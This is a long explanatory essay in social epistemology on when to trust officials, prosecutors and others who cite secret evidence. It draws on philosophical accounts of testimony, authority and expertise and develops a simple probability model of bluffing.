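# Epistemic authority without expertise: when to trust people who hold information one cannot check

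## What does it mean to be an authority without being an expert?

A person has epistemic authority on a question when other people have good reason to give that person's word special weight. The usual examples are experts, such as a doctor on a rash or a virologist on a pandemic. But people also believe speakers who have no special skill, because they have seen something their listeners have not. For example, a minister has read a classified report, a prosecutor holds the case file, and a company has the results of its own internal tests. The topic belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people depend on one another for what they know. It matters in practice because the speaker in these cases usually cannot show the material to the public, or prefers not to.

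Stuart Benjamin, a law professor, wrote about this problem on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog. He had opposed the Iraq war from the start. Invading looked to him like an even-money bet that wins only on snake eyes, a 1 in 36 roll. But he hesitated because the Bush administration seemed so sure that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Bush had information that Benjamin could not see, and if the weapons existed, the war was a much closer call. Benjamin decided that the public case was so spotty that the secret information probably did not add much, though he admits this was an educated guess.

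Benjamin's other example was Mike Nifong, the North Carolina prosecutor who brought the Duke University lacrosse case. Nifong said there was "no doubt a sexual assault took place" and added details, such as the accuser struggling to breathe. Benjamin assumed, like most people he knew, that such a confident prosecutor must have a lot of evidence. As far as Benjamin could later tell, Nifong had only the accuser's own statements, which contradicted one another.

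Benjamin asked whether there are any useful guideposts for deferring to self-serving claims that rest on superior information, or whether people have to judge each claim as it comes. His further examples favour neither trust nor doubt. The doubters were right about the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which President Johnson and the Pentagon misrepresented. They were also right about General DeWitt, who cited his access to information to justify interning Japanese Americans in the Second World War and who, Benjamin writes, fabricated and lied. But many people also believed that Julius Rosenberg and Alger Hiss were innocent, and Benjamin takes it as now clear that the government had the evidence against both. He also counts the airstrikes that President Clinton ordered during the Lewinsky scandal, which critics called a diversion and which looked different after September 11, 2001. This example is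 weaker than the others, because the later attacks are evidence that the threat was real but hardly evidence that any particular target was what the administration claimed.

A blanket rule to believe or disbelieve officials fails on this list. A better rule needs more precise terms, because "authority" and "expert" each cover several different relations between a speaker and a listener.

### Testimony, authority and expertise

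Philosophers use "testimony" for almost any case of one person telling another something, not only in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out rival definitions. C. A. J. Coady holds that speakers testify only if they have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Peter Graham requires only that they intend the audience to believe they do. An impostor who hints at a ministry file he has never seen is therefore testifying, though dishonestly, under Graham's definition but not under Coady's. Graham's definition is more useful here because a listener who cannot see the file cannot tell the impostor from a real official.

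The same literature contains a long dispute about whether to trust speakers by default. Reductionists, following David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it. The two groups would probably reach similar conclusions about Benjamin's cases. If a speaker stands to gain from being believed, that counts against believing him by default, so a non-reductionist would want further reasons too.

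Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga adopts his local weather forecaster's credence in rain as his own, so if hers is 60 per cent, his is too.

The most useful definition of epistemic authority comes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022). It defines authority relative to a domain, a time and an epistemic good such as knowledge or understanding. Slightly simplified, A is an epistemic authority for S in these respects if and only if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's goals in the domain, and that A has this ability because A is in a substantially more advanced epistemic position than S.

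It is worth going through the clauses with a secret file in mind.

- *For S, in a domain.* Authority is a relation between two parties. An official who has read the report may be an authority for the public on what it contains, but not for the colleague down the corridor who has read it too.
- *At a time.* Jäger's example is a trusted doctor who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day; the patient should stop treating her as an authority. Authority from access can end more simply. Once someone publishes the file, the official has no advantage left, whereas a virologist is still a virologist after publishing her data.
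- *Substantially advanced.* If one person is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 78 per cent, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority for the second.
- *Truly believes.* On some rival accounts S's belief is enough, which makes an authority of any charlatan with an audience. On others the superior position is enough, whether or not S has noticed it. Jäger wants both.
- *Able and prepared to help.* An official who knows the truth and intends to mislead is no authority on this definition, however much he has read. Neither is one whom the law forbids to tell S anything at all.

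Without the condition about what S believes, the definition is simpler. An epistemic authority is a person or source in a much better position than the listener to know about some matter, and able and willing to help the listener learn about it. By this definition, it is doubtful that Nifong was ever an authority on whether the assault happened, because the file he had as prosecutor contained very little.

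Expertise, as distinct from authority, is a large body of knowledge and skill in a subject, well beyond what most people have. This definition adds skill to Alvin Goldman's account, which Jäger calls the most influential. Goldman argued in 2001 that an expert's true beliefs about a subject must pass a threshold that does not depend on comparison with anyone else. In 2018 he wrote that an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people, and that the absolute number of true ones is very substantial. Knowing one fact therefore does not make someone an expert, nor does being the best-informed person in a room where nobody knows much.

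Neither definition implies the other. Someone who tells a stranger the time is an authority on that point for that stranger, though telling the time is not a discipline. Someone who phones from another part of the world to report that the sun is shining there knows it through what Jäger calls a "purely positional advantage". A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe while knowing little ichthyology. Conversely, a brilliant specialist who cannot or will not explain anything to outsiders meets Goldman's threshold for expertise but is not an authority for them.

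The difference between having expertise and merely having information affects how much of their own judgement people give up when they defer. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a layperson facing an expert as someone who has not done the inquiry, could not competently do it, cannot assess the evidence it produced, and may not even understand that evidence. He concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to the people he accepts as experts, and that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. When a minister cites a classified report, the listener has not seen the evidence, so the first of Hardwig's conditions holds, but the other three may well be false. Many listeners could understand the report if they were given it, and some would understand it better than the minister. Hardwig's case for giving up one's own judgement does not fully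 apply to these listeners, because it relies heavily on the layperson's lack of competence.

Deference about the contents of the file does carry over. Benjamin more or less limited his deference to this: he was ready to take Bush's information seriously on whether the weapons existed, but he judged for himself whether the war was a good bet.

### More evidence or better judgement

Roussos (2020) explains in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that many philosophers and statisticians follow Haim Gaifman in using "expert" for any source whose credence you would adopt as your own merely on learning what it is. An expert in this formal sense needs no skill, and Roussos gives a weather app as an example.

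Ned Hall divided the experts we defer to into two kinds. We defer to a database-expert because they have more evidence, and to an analyst-expert because they are better at weighing evidence. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) is about objective chance, the probability an event has regardless of what anyone thinks, and why known chances should guide credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, Hall thought that chance itself is an analyst-expert.

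The two call for different arithmetic. Write P for the listener's credences and H for the claim in question. For a database-expert who has everything the listener has and more, the rule is

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x.

The listener simply copies the number. An analyst-expert may lack something the listener knows. Call that extra information X, and write P′ for the analyst's credences. The rule is then

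P(H | the analyst's credences are P′) = P′(H | X),

so the listener adopts the credence the analyst would have after taking X into account. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a weapons programme at 20 per cent, but would put it at 60 per cent if a certain shipping record were genuine. A listener who knows that the record is genuine should go to 60. Copying the 20 would throw away the one thing the listener had to contribute.

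Both rules describe complete deference, which few real speakers earn. Some philosophers go further and say that an authority's word should replace the listener's own reasons, a view called preemption. But the distinction between database-experts and analyst-experts is useful even when a speaker deserves much less deference. A person who claims to have secret evidence is asking to be treated as a database-expert. Listeners can easily start treating them as an analyst-expert too, although a security clearance doesn't make anyone good at weighing evidence.

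Argumentation theory, the study of everyday reasoning and its standard patterns, arrived at a similar division. Douglas Walton and his co-authors describe a pattern they call argument from position to know. *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know* (Botting, 2018) lays out the pattern: a source is in a position to know about some domain and asserts a claim in that domain, therefore the claim is true. Argument from expert opinion is a sub-type. Each comes with critical questions that a listener should ask before accepting the conclusion.

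| What the listener asks about | Argument from position to know | Argument from expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Is the source in a position to know whether the claim is true? | How credible is the source as an expert, and is the claim in the source's own field? |
| Honesty | Is the source honest, trustworthy and reliable? | Is the expert personally reliable? |
| What the source asserted | Did the source really assert the claim? | What did the expert assert, and does it imply the claim? |
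| Other experts | (no question) | Does the claim agree with what other experts assert? |
| Evidence | (no question) | Does the expert's assertion rest on evidence? |

The two gaps in the middle column are harmless when a passer-by says that the pharmacy is shut, because she has just walked past it and nobody needs a second opinion. They matter when a prosecutor announces the conclusion of an investigation. He did not see the event but inferred something from material he read. Questions about his evidence and about how other people read it therefore matter as much as they would for an expert, yet he is asking the public to accept his conclusion without the answers.

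anotherpanacea's blog post *Against Deference* (2010) accuses the philosopher Miranda Fricker of conflating two requests. One is to a witness: "You were there, I wasn't, what did you see?" The other asks someone who has studied a matter what they know about it. Nifong had not been there, but his statement sounded like an answer to the first request.

### What the listener takes on trust

A listener who accepts a claim based on material they cannot see also accepts that the speaker has relevant material, reads it competently (which includes noticing bad sources), and honestly reports what it supports.

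These can fail separately. DeWitt's failure, on Benjamin's telling, was one of honesty. On Iraq, Benjamin thinks that Bush may have believed he knew far more than the public did, when what he had was unreliable, some of it from an informant codenamed Curveball; that looks more like a failure of reading. The impostor with the imaginary file fails on access. The requirements also compound. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three hold. (The claim might still be true if one of them fails, but then the speaker's word is no longer much of a reason to believe it.)

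A minister who has read an intelligence briefing has only limited access to the evidence, through a summary that other people wrote, and he may have no training in weighing intelligence. Hardwig observes that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who possesses the evidence. Here the chain runs from the public to the minister, from the minister to the analysts, and from the analysts to their sources. Botting adds that testimony should be "doubt-preserving", meaning that it cannot justify a firmer attitude in the person who relies on it than the original speaker expressed. This constraint is easy to break along the chain. If the analysts wrote "probably" and the minister tells parliament "certainly", his extra confidence is unjustified, and parliament has no way to notice.

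An intelligence analyst who worked on the same briefing has the files and the training, and so is both a database-expert and an analyst-expert. Outsiders still cannot see the files, but they may be able to learn something about the skill from the analyst's record on other questions or from colleagues in the field, so they have to take less on trust.

A judge who has read a sealed file falls somewhere between an expert and a person who merely has access to the information. Judges are practised at weighing evidence in general and usually have nothing to gain from the answer, so it is easier to trust a judge's honesty than that of a minister with a policy to defend. Whether the judge is competent to assess the file depends on what is in it. Legal training does not help much if the question depends on the chemistry of nerve agents.

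The eyewitness is the purest case of authority without expertise. She has access because she was there, and the only skills she needs are eyesight and memory, which most people have, though both can fail. As long as she keeps to what she saw (a man ran out of the shop), Walton's three questions for a source in a position to know cover most of what a listener should ask. If she adds that the man was fleeing a robbery, she is drawing an inference, and having been there gives her only a limited advantage in that. Unlike the minister, the analyst and the judge, who could hand their documents to somebody else, she cannot hand over what she saw.

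### Whether anyone can check

More broadly, claims based on information the listener cannot see call for quite different amounts of caution, depending on whether anyone will ever be able to check them against the facts.

The listener can check some claims later. Jäger discusses an example from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain evening. A layperson could not have made the calculation, but can go outside and look. Claims based on secret information can also become checkable, as when an army occupies the country and can search for the weapons, or a court unseals the file. The listener may never be able to check other claims, but somebody else can check them now, such as a second analyst with the same clearance or a judge who demands the documents. A few claims are impossible for anyone to check, such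 as a report of a dying man's last words from the only person who heard them, when the man left no other trace of what he meant.

A speaker who expects the file to be made public has a reason to be careful now, before anyone can check it. If the speaker's earlier claims have since become public, listeners also have a record to judge by. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on testimony gives the example of a friend who says he has a new puppy. He is easy to trust partly because on past occasions his listener could go to his house and see the puppy. With weather forecasters, anyone can check the record by counting. Roussos calls a forecaster calibrated if the events given a probability of 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time.

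For many of the claims that worried Benjamin, there are far fewer past cases to count. Governments rarely go to war over secret intelligence, and each case differs from the last. Roussos himself notes that calibration is no use for one-off events. So a listener may have hardly any record by which to judge the speaker, even if the truth eventually comes out, and that may happen long after the decision that depended on it.

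## How far should a claim of secret evidence change what a listener believes?

Suppose a minister announces that a classified report shows a neighbouring country has a weapons programme. A listener who had put the chance at 30 per cent must now decide how much to change that estimate. Philosophers give two general answers. On the preemption view, the authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons, so he adopts the authority's belief. On the total evidence view, it is one more piece of evidence, possibly a very strong one, which he weighs with everything else he knows. The debate is mostly about experts, and some of the arguments for preemption fail when the speaker has secret information but no expertise.

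### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who made it about political authority. Linda Zagzebski later adapted it to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz at length before attacking him. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. On some range of questions the authority is wrong less often than the listener, and the listener can tell which questions these are.
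2. The listener has no other relevant information.
3. If he makes up his own mind first and then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight, he will still sometimes go against it.
4. Where he sides with the authority, he makes mistakes at the authority's rate. Where he goes against it, he makes them at his own higher rate.
5. So he reaches the authority's level only by following it every time.
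6. So the authority's word should replace his own reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that the authority gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the listener gets 70 right, and their mistakes are independent. Then both are right on 63 questions, only the authority is right on 27, only the listener is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3. A listener who always follows the authority scores 90. A listener who keeps his own answer in half of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random, scores 80 on average.

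Zagzebski also cites an experiment in which rats and people predict whether a light will flash green or red. It flashes green 75 per cent of the time. Rats always pick green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People pick green about 75 per cent of the time, so they can expect to be right only 62.5 per cent of the time. She takes this as support for always following an authority once one has identified it.

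When someone believes on authority, the authority's view replaces his other reasons in the sense that he keeps them but does not use them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she does not weigh these things against the law.

### Following an authority without giving up one's reasons

Lackey points out that the argument does not establish its last step. Even if a listener should follow the authority every time, he could do so by giving its word more weight than all his other reasons. He would score the same 90 without setting those reasons aside.

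She also denies that following every time is the best policy, because a listener who follows the authority except when he knows it is wrong does better. In the example above, if he can recognise three of the seven questions on which only he is right, he scores 93. He has to use his own evidence to recognise them, which Raz excludes by making the large assumption that the listener has no other relevant information.

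Zagzebski accepts that people may stop treating someone as an authority when he says something outrageous. But Lackey argues that a claim is outrageous only in light of everything else one knows, so noticing this already looks like weighing the claim against other evidence. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, replies in *Preemptive Authority* that outrageousness is not itself a reason to reject an expert's judgement, because some outrageous judgements are true, though he thinks laypeople can still reject some of them on other grounds. According to Jäger, these grounds include disagreement among authorities, logical mistakes, and false implications for other subjects. When the evidence is secret, other authorities may not have seen it, so the listener can learn little from their silence.

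Preemption looks worse once belief comes in degrees. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger summarises, considers a listener who already has a good reason r for a claim p and then learns that an authority believes p. Call the authority's belief a. She argues that

Pr(p | a and r) > Pr(p | a),

so a listener who drops r ends up less confident than he should be. The invented numbers illustrate this. The authority and the listener agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of them, which is about 95 per cent. Where they disagree, the authority is right on 27 out of 34, or about 79 per cent. A listener who ignores his own view and puts 90 per cent on every answer is too cautious in the first group and too confident in the second. His own judgement never changes which answer he should give, but it does change how sure he should be.

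Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has probably considered r already, so a listener who adds it counts it twice. Jäger answers that "the authority believes p, partly because of r" is a different reason from r, and sees no obstacle to combining them. The reasons are distinct, but r may add almost nothing if the authority has already taken full account of it. The gain from 90 to 95 per cent in the example depends on the listener's mistakes being independent of the authority's.

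Lackey warns that people who rely wholly on an authority have no reason to look for evidence of their own, and have very little left if they later reject that authority.

*Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a form of epistemic authority meant to avoid Lackey's criticisms. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower preemption thesis, on which one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. For claims based on secret evidence, though, the total evidence view seems clearly better.

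### If the speaker only has access

The minister is much more likely than the public to be right about what the report contains, so that part of the track-record argument is correct. If he is honest and says the report is 40 pages long, listeners should not average that figure with their own guesses.

The assumption that the listener has no other relevant information is usually false. The public knows things about the neighbouring country, and some people know a lot. They may know more than the minister about everything outside the report.

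The minister's judgement may also be no better than his listeners'. Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption, arguing that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think it results from "a superior evaluation of the layperson's own evidence". If so, the layperson should stop relying directly on that evidence, because someone better at evaluating it has already done so. This is plausible for a doctor who has heard the patient's symptoms, but a minister who has read a report may not have evaluated the listener's evidence at all.

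Zagzebski's starting cases have a similar limit. McMyler describes them in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* as cases in which I trust the way another person forms her belief more than the way I would form it myself. A listener who simply hasn't seen the report need not trust the minister's way of reading it more than his own.

The listener also has to identify the questions on which the speaker is more reliable. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that whether someone has authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief on that question is, which is much narrower than being an expert in the field. A minister's good general record may therefore be weak evidence for this report. It may even mislead, because a speaker can be accurate on most occasions and lie on the few when lying is useful. Lackey raises a related objection to preemption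 in a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. Jäger explains that predatory experts systematically abuse people's trust. A well-known example is Larry Nassar, the USA Gymnastics doctor who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women.

Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then reach their own verdict. But a good adviser in her sense explains the reasons for a view, and a speaker with secret evidence often cannot. The listener must then judge whether the speaker is reliable. Lackey allows for this too. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue may still have plenty of evidence that the forensic scientist is reliable.

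### What the speaker would think if told what you know

A listener with relevant knowledge of his own should adjust the speaker's credence to account for that knowledge. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga imagines secretly seeding the clouds while a weather forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. He thinks his own probability should be roughly what hers would be if someone told her about the seeding. This is the rule for what Hall calls an analyst-expert.

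The rule is harder to apply to a secret report. Suppose the minister is 90 per cent confident because of satellite pictures of lorries entering a plant at night. The listener used to work there and knows that the plant is a dairy, which always loads at night. If learning this would lower the minister's confidence to 40 per cent, and the listener trusts his judgement, the listener should be 40 per cent confident too. But if the report rests on an intercepted phone call, learning about the dairy would hardly change the minister's confidence. The listener does not know which kind of evidence the minister has, so he has to guess how much his own information matters.

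The listener can ask the minister whether he knew about the dairy and whether it changes his mind, and the minister can answer without publishing the report. But he must understand the report well enough to do so. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so, without giving her any details of the tests. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is right, but she cannot answer questions about it, and Lackey thinks this makes her flat assertion improper. A minister who has read only the conclusion of a briefing is in much the same position.

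Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely appropriate, even to good advisers. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He adds that people should be less than certain of their ability to pick good advisers. Deference should therefore usually be partial, and a listener can use a small probability model to work out how much to defer to someone who claims to have secret evidence.

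### A model of bluffing

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. To use it, the listener turns his credence into odds. A credence of 0.3 gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

and odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

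The listener hears the minister say that secret evidence supports p but never sees the report, so he needs the likelihood ratio for the minister's statement. Suppose supporting evidence turns up with probability h if p is true and f if p is false. Assume also that a speaker who has such evidence always reports it, and that a speaker who lacks it still claims to have it with probability m, the unsupported-claim rate, whether or not p is true.

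If p is true, the listener hears the claim either because the evidence exists (h) or because it does not and the speaker bluffs ((1 − h)m). The same reasoning applies if p is false, with f in place of h. So the likelihood ratio is

(h + (1 − h)m) / (f + (1 − f)m).

This example uses a prior of 0.3, h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, chosen only for illustration. With these values the evidence is fairly good, as it is eight times as likely to turn up if p is true as if p is false. The last column of the table shows the results for perfect evidence, which always turns up if p is true and never if p is false.

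| m | Chance of hearing the claim if p is true | Chance of hearing it if p is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence in p | New credence if the evidence is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

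Even a little bluffing makes the announcement much weaker evidence, since raising m from 0 to 0.1 nearly halves the likelihood ratio. At m = 0.6, the minister's announcement changes the listener's confidence by only eight percentage points. If the minister would make the claim no matter what, it should not change the listener's confidence at all.

The last column follows from the fact that the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/m. The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator, f + (1 − f)m, equals m + f(1 − m), which is at least m. The ratio is therefore at most 1/m. Perfect evidence, with h = 1 and f = 0, reaches this limit.

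So a speaker's readiness to bluff limits how far his word can change a listener's belief, however good his evidence is. To go from 30 per cent to 90 per cent, a listener needs a likelihood ratio of 21, so m must be below 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent, which is a demanding standard for a politician in the middle of an argument. The same arithmetic applies to DNA evidence. If a profile occurs in one person in a billion, but the laboratory would wrongly report a match one time in a thousand, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000.

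The listener rarely knows m, but for a single claim he can use an average. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the minister never bluffs and that he bluffs 60 per cent of the time when he has nothing. The average is 0.3, so his credence in p should rise from 30 to 50 per cent. He should also think worse of the minister, because bluffers make such claims more often. The probability that this minister is a bluffer rises from 50 to about 70 per cent, or to about 86 per cent if the listener's credence in p started at 1 per cent. Elga's reaction to the eggplants is an extreme version of this loss of trust.

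### What makes bluffing more or less likely

The most obvious influence on m is what the speaker gains if people believe him. A minister who wants a war has a reason to claim he has secret evidence, and so does a prosecutor who has already announced that a crime took place. Even an official who sincerely believes p because of the public evidence may claim to have secret evidence too, thinking it a harmless exaggeration.

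The value of m when p is false matters most, because the limit on the likelihood ratio comes from its denominator. A speaker who exaggerates only when he is right does a listener little harm, but the listener would need some reason to think that the speaker can tell when he is right.

What the speaker stands to lose also matters. Someone who expects to lose his job if the evidence turns out not to exist will bluff less often, and penalties can be designed with this in mind. Vivid detail is a much poorer sign of honesty when nobody can check it. The details that Nifong added made his account sound better supported, but he faced no penalty for them at the time.

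When a claim goes against the speaker's interest, m is usually low. Suppose a minister who has been pressing for war announces that secret reports indicate there are no weapons. Let p now be the claim that there are none, with the same prior of 0.3 and the same h and f. If m is 0.02, the likelihood ratio is about 6.8 and the listener's credence rises to about 0.74. The most it could reach is about 0.77, the figure for a speaker who never bluffs, because the ratio cannot exceed h/f, which is 8 here. A claim against interest removes most of the doubt about the speaker's honesty but does not improve the evidence. The listener also has to judge the speaker's interest correctly, since an official may admit to a small failure to hide a larger one.

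Silence can also be informative. In the model, the likelihood ratio for hearing no claim is (1 − h)/(1 − f), and m drops out because someone who stays silent has not bluffed. With the same numbers, silence should lower the listener's belief from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent. So a minister who badly wants to persuade parliament but never mentions secret evidence probably has none. The real effect is often smaller, because the law may forbid people who have evidence from even hinting at it.

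### Several officials, one report

Governments often present secret claims through several people. If three officials each had separate evidence and bluffed independently, with m = 0.3, the listener could multiply three likelihood ratios of 2.3 to get about 12.6, which would give a credence of 0.84. Elga notes that anyone who combines many advisers' opinions has to allow for how independently the advisers reached them. Officials who cite the same report are not independent.

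If the other two officials are only repeating what the minister told them, they add nothing, and the listener should stay at 0.50. If all three have read the report themselves and would decide independently whether to bluff, the probability that all three would make an unsupported claim is only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. Substituting this for m gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 and a credence of 0.74. More readers could raise the credence towards 0.77 but never past it, because they all depend on one report. If that report rests on one unreliable informant, they could all be honest and all be wrong.

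Officials in the same government share an interest in being believed, so their decisions to bluff are probably not independent. Confirmation from an opposition member who has read the secret report is stronger evidence than confirmation from another minister.

### Honest mistakes and other omissions

A speaker can be honest and still wrong about what the evidence supports. The model has no separate term for this, but a listener can allow for it by redefining h and f as the probabilities that the speaker would sincerely think he had support if p were true and if p were false. Suppose careless reading raises f from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves h at 0.8. Then even with m = 0, the likelihood ratio is only 2.7 and the listener's credence rises to 0.53, about the same as with the careful minister who bluffs 30 per cent of the time. Benjamin suspected Bush of this kind of error, and evidence that Bush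 was sincere would not have answered that suspicion.

Selection has a similar effect. Large intelligence archives contain so much material that something in them will seem to support almost any claim. If a supporting item turns up 95 per cent of the time when p is true but also 60 per cent of the time when it is false, an honest report of that item should raise the listener's probability for p only from 0.30 to about 0.40. The speaker may also omit contrary evidence, which the model does not account for. The model treats evidence as either present or absent, so it also does not cover a speaker who describes weak evidence as strong.

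Secret evidence may also overlap with public evidence. If the listener has already taken into account a newspaper story based on a leak of the same report, updating on the minister's claim counts the report twice, and the listener may have no way to find this out.

### Believing and acting

People often have to act on a claim they do not fully believe. McMyler observes, in a later article that Jäger cites, that one can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but that believing an epistemic authority requires trusting it for the truth. Someone may leave a building because the fire chief orders it and still doubt that there is a fire.

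What a listener should do also depends on the possible losses from acting and from not acting. A precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth taking at any probability above 1 per cent. A listener who goes from 30 to 50 per cent on the minister's word should change his mind only about actions whose break-even probability lies between those two figures. A precaution worth taking at 10 per cent was already justified before the minister spoke, and a step that needs 90 per cent is still unjustified. Some steps, such as the war that Benjamin opposed, need more justification than belief in the claim.

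How readily people act on such claims can in turn affect m. If parliament approves extra money whenever a minister mentions a secret report, ministers have more reason to mention one, so parliament should believe them less.

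## Why are claims based on secret information hard to contest?

Someone who doubts one doctor can ask another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson could reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each specialist gives, and how each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree;
- the opinion of people qualified to judge experts, including the credentials they award;
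- the specialists' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Goldman mostly considers evidence that is public but hard for outsiders to follow. When the evidence is secret, all five of his ways to judge experts become less useful, though to different degrees.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence when the file is closed

Goldman doubts that laypeople can often judge an expert's argument on its merits, even in a public dispute, because they cannot tell whether many of its premises are true. But they can watch the experts debate, and if one answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less trust in quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give those too. A minister who relies on a classified report has an excuse for not answering, so this counts against him much less than it normally would. His critic cannot rebut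 evidence he has never heard, and may look outmatched.

Agreement among experts is worth something only if they are more likely to agree when they are right. Suppose X believes a claim H, and Y believes it too. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds to the case for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

A guru's devoted follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he copies the guru 80 per cent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. To satisfy the inequality, Y must either have his own source of information or examine X's reasons critically enough to catch some of his mistakes. Commentators who have not seen the report cannot examine the minister's reasons, and few have their own source inside a foreign weapons plant. If a hundred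 of them simply take his word for it, their agreement gives the listener no further evidence.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since an institution awards them when it agrees that a trainee knows the methods and basic facts of a field. Credentials can reassure the public that an analyst is generally competent, but they are little help in judging a minister, who can read the report because he holds an office he got for reasons other than expertise.

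Interests are much easier for outsiders to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from which studies the companies chose to fund, but readers could discover the gap because both sets of studies were public. Nobody outside the government can compare the minister's reading of the report with a disinterested one, so outsiders can see that he has a motive but not how far it has affected what he says.

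Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. His example is a predicted eclipse, which anyone can check on the day by looking up. People who keep seeing such predictions come true can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that astronomers know something they don't. But a claim about a classified file may never become checkable. The people who hold the files also decide which old ones to release, and they have a reason to prefer their successes. An agency that was right in 60 of 100 cases might release the files on 30 successes and 5 failures, which would give it a public success rate of 86 per cent instead of 60.

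### What outsiders can still test

The simplest check that requires no access to the secret information is consistency. Two officials who have read the same report should not describe it in incompatible ways, and a speaker should not become more certain from one week to the next without new material. A contradiction shows that somebody is wrong, though not who. Passing this test means less than failing it, because officials can easily rehearse a consistent story.

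Specific claims are easier to test than vague ones. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients cannot verify this, mainly because it is unclear what "best" means, but they can verify which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces. Similarly, if a minister names a site, a month and a quantity, later events could show the claim to be false. Vivid detail that nobody can check, like Nifong's, does not make a claim easier to test.

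Outsiders can also compare the claim with what they already know. The Intercept's *Donald Trump and the Art of Spinning Secrets Into Lies* (2016) describes what Trump said after his first classified briefings as a presidential candidate. He said that one thing had shocked him but did not say what it was, and nobody outside the room could check this. He also said he could tell from his briefers' body language that the country's leaders had not followed their experts' recommendations. People who know how American intelligence officers work had some reason to doubt this, because the officers pride themselves on keeping politics out of briefings. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, publicly questioned it.

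Predictions are the best test of claims based on secret information, when the speaker will make any. In The Forward's *Barack Obama Asks Americans To Trust Him When History Proves We Cannot*, Leonard Fein recalls meeting Israel's chief of military intelligence in 1973. The general told him that Egypt and Syria could not make war on Israel and knew it, and that if they tried, Israeli forces would be in Cairo and Damascus within three days. The war began a few weeks later and was hard fought, with many casualties. The general probably believed what he said, and he had better access to intelligence than almost anyone, but listeners who relied on him learned he was wrong only when the war started.

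### "If you knew what I know, you would agree"

A speaker who has run out of public arguments can still say that his critics would agree with him if they had seen what he has. President Obama said something close to this in June 2013, when Charlie Rose asked whether he thought a no-fly zone over Syria was unnecessary. Obama answered that people who had not been in the Situation Room, going through the intelligence and questioning the military, would find it "kind of hard" to understand the complexities (The American Presidency Project, *Interview with Charlie Rose*, 2013). Fein called this a classic governmental dodge and paraphrased it as "If you knew what I know, you'd realize I am right."

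That is somewhat unfair to Obama, because Fein quotes only the last sentence of a long answer. Obama had just said that 90 per cent of the deaths in Syria did not come from air strikes, so grounding the air force would not stop most of the killing. He asked whether protecting a humanitarian corridor from missiles would mean bombing Damascus, and whether the military had mapped the chemical weapons sites well enough to avoid hitting one. People without a clearance could judge the first two points, and probably needed secret information only for the third.

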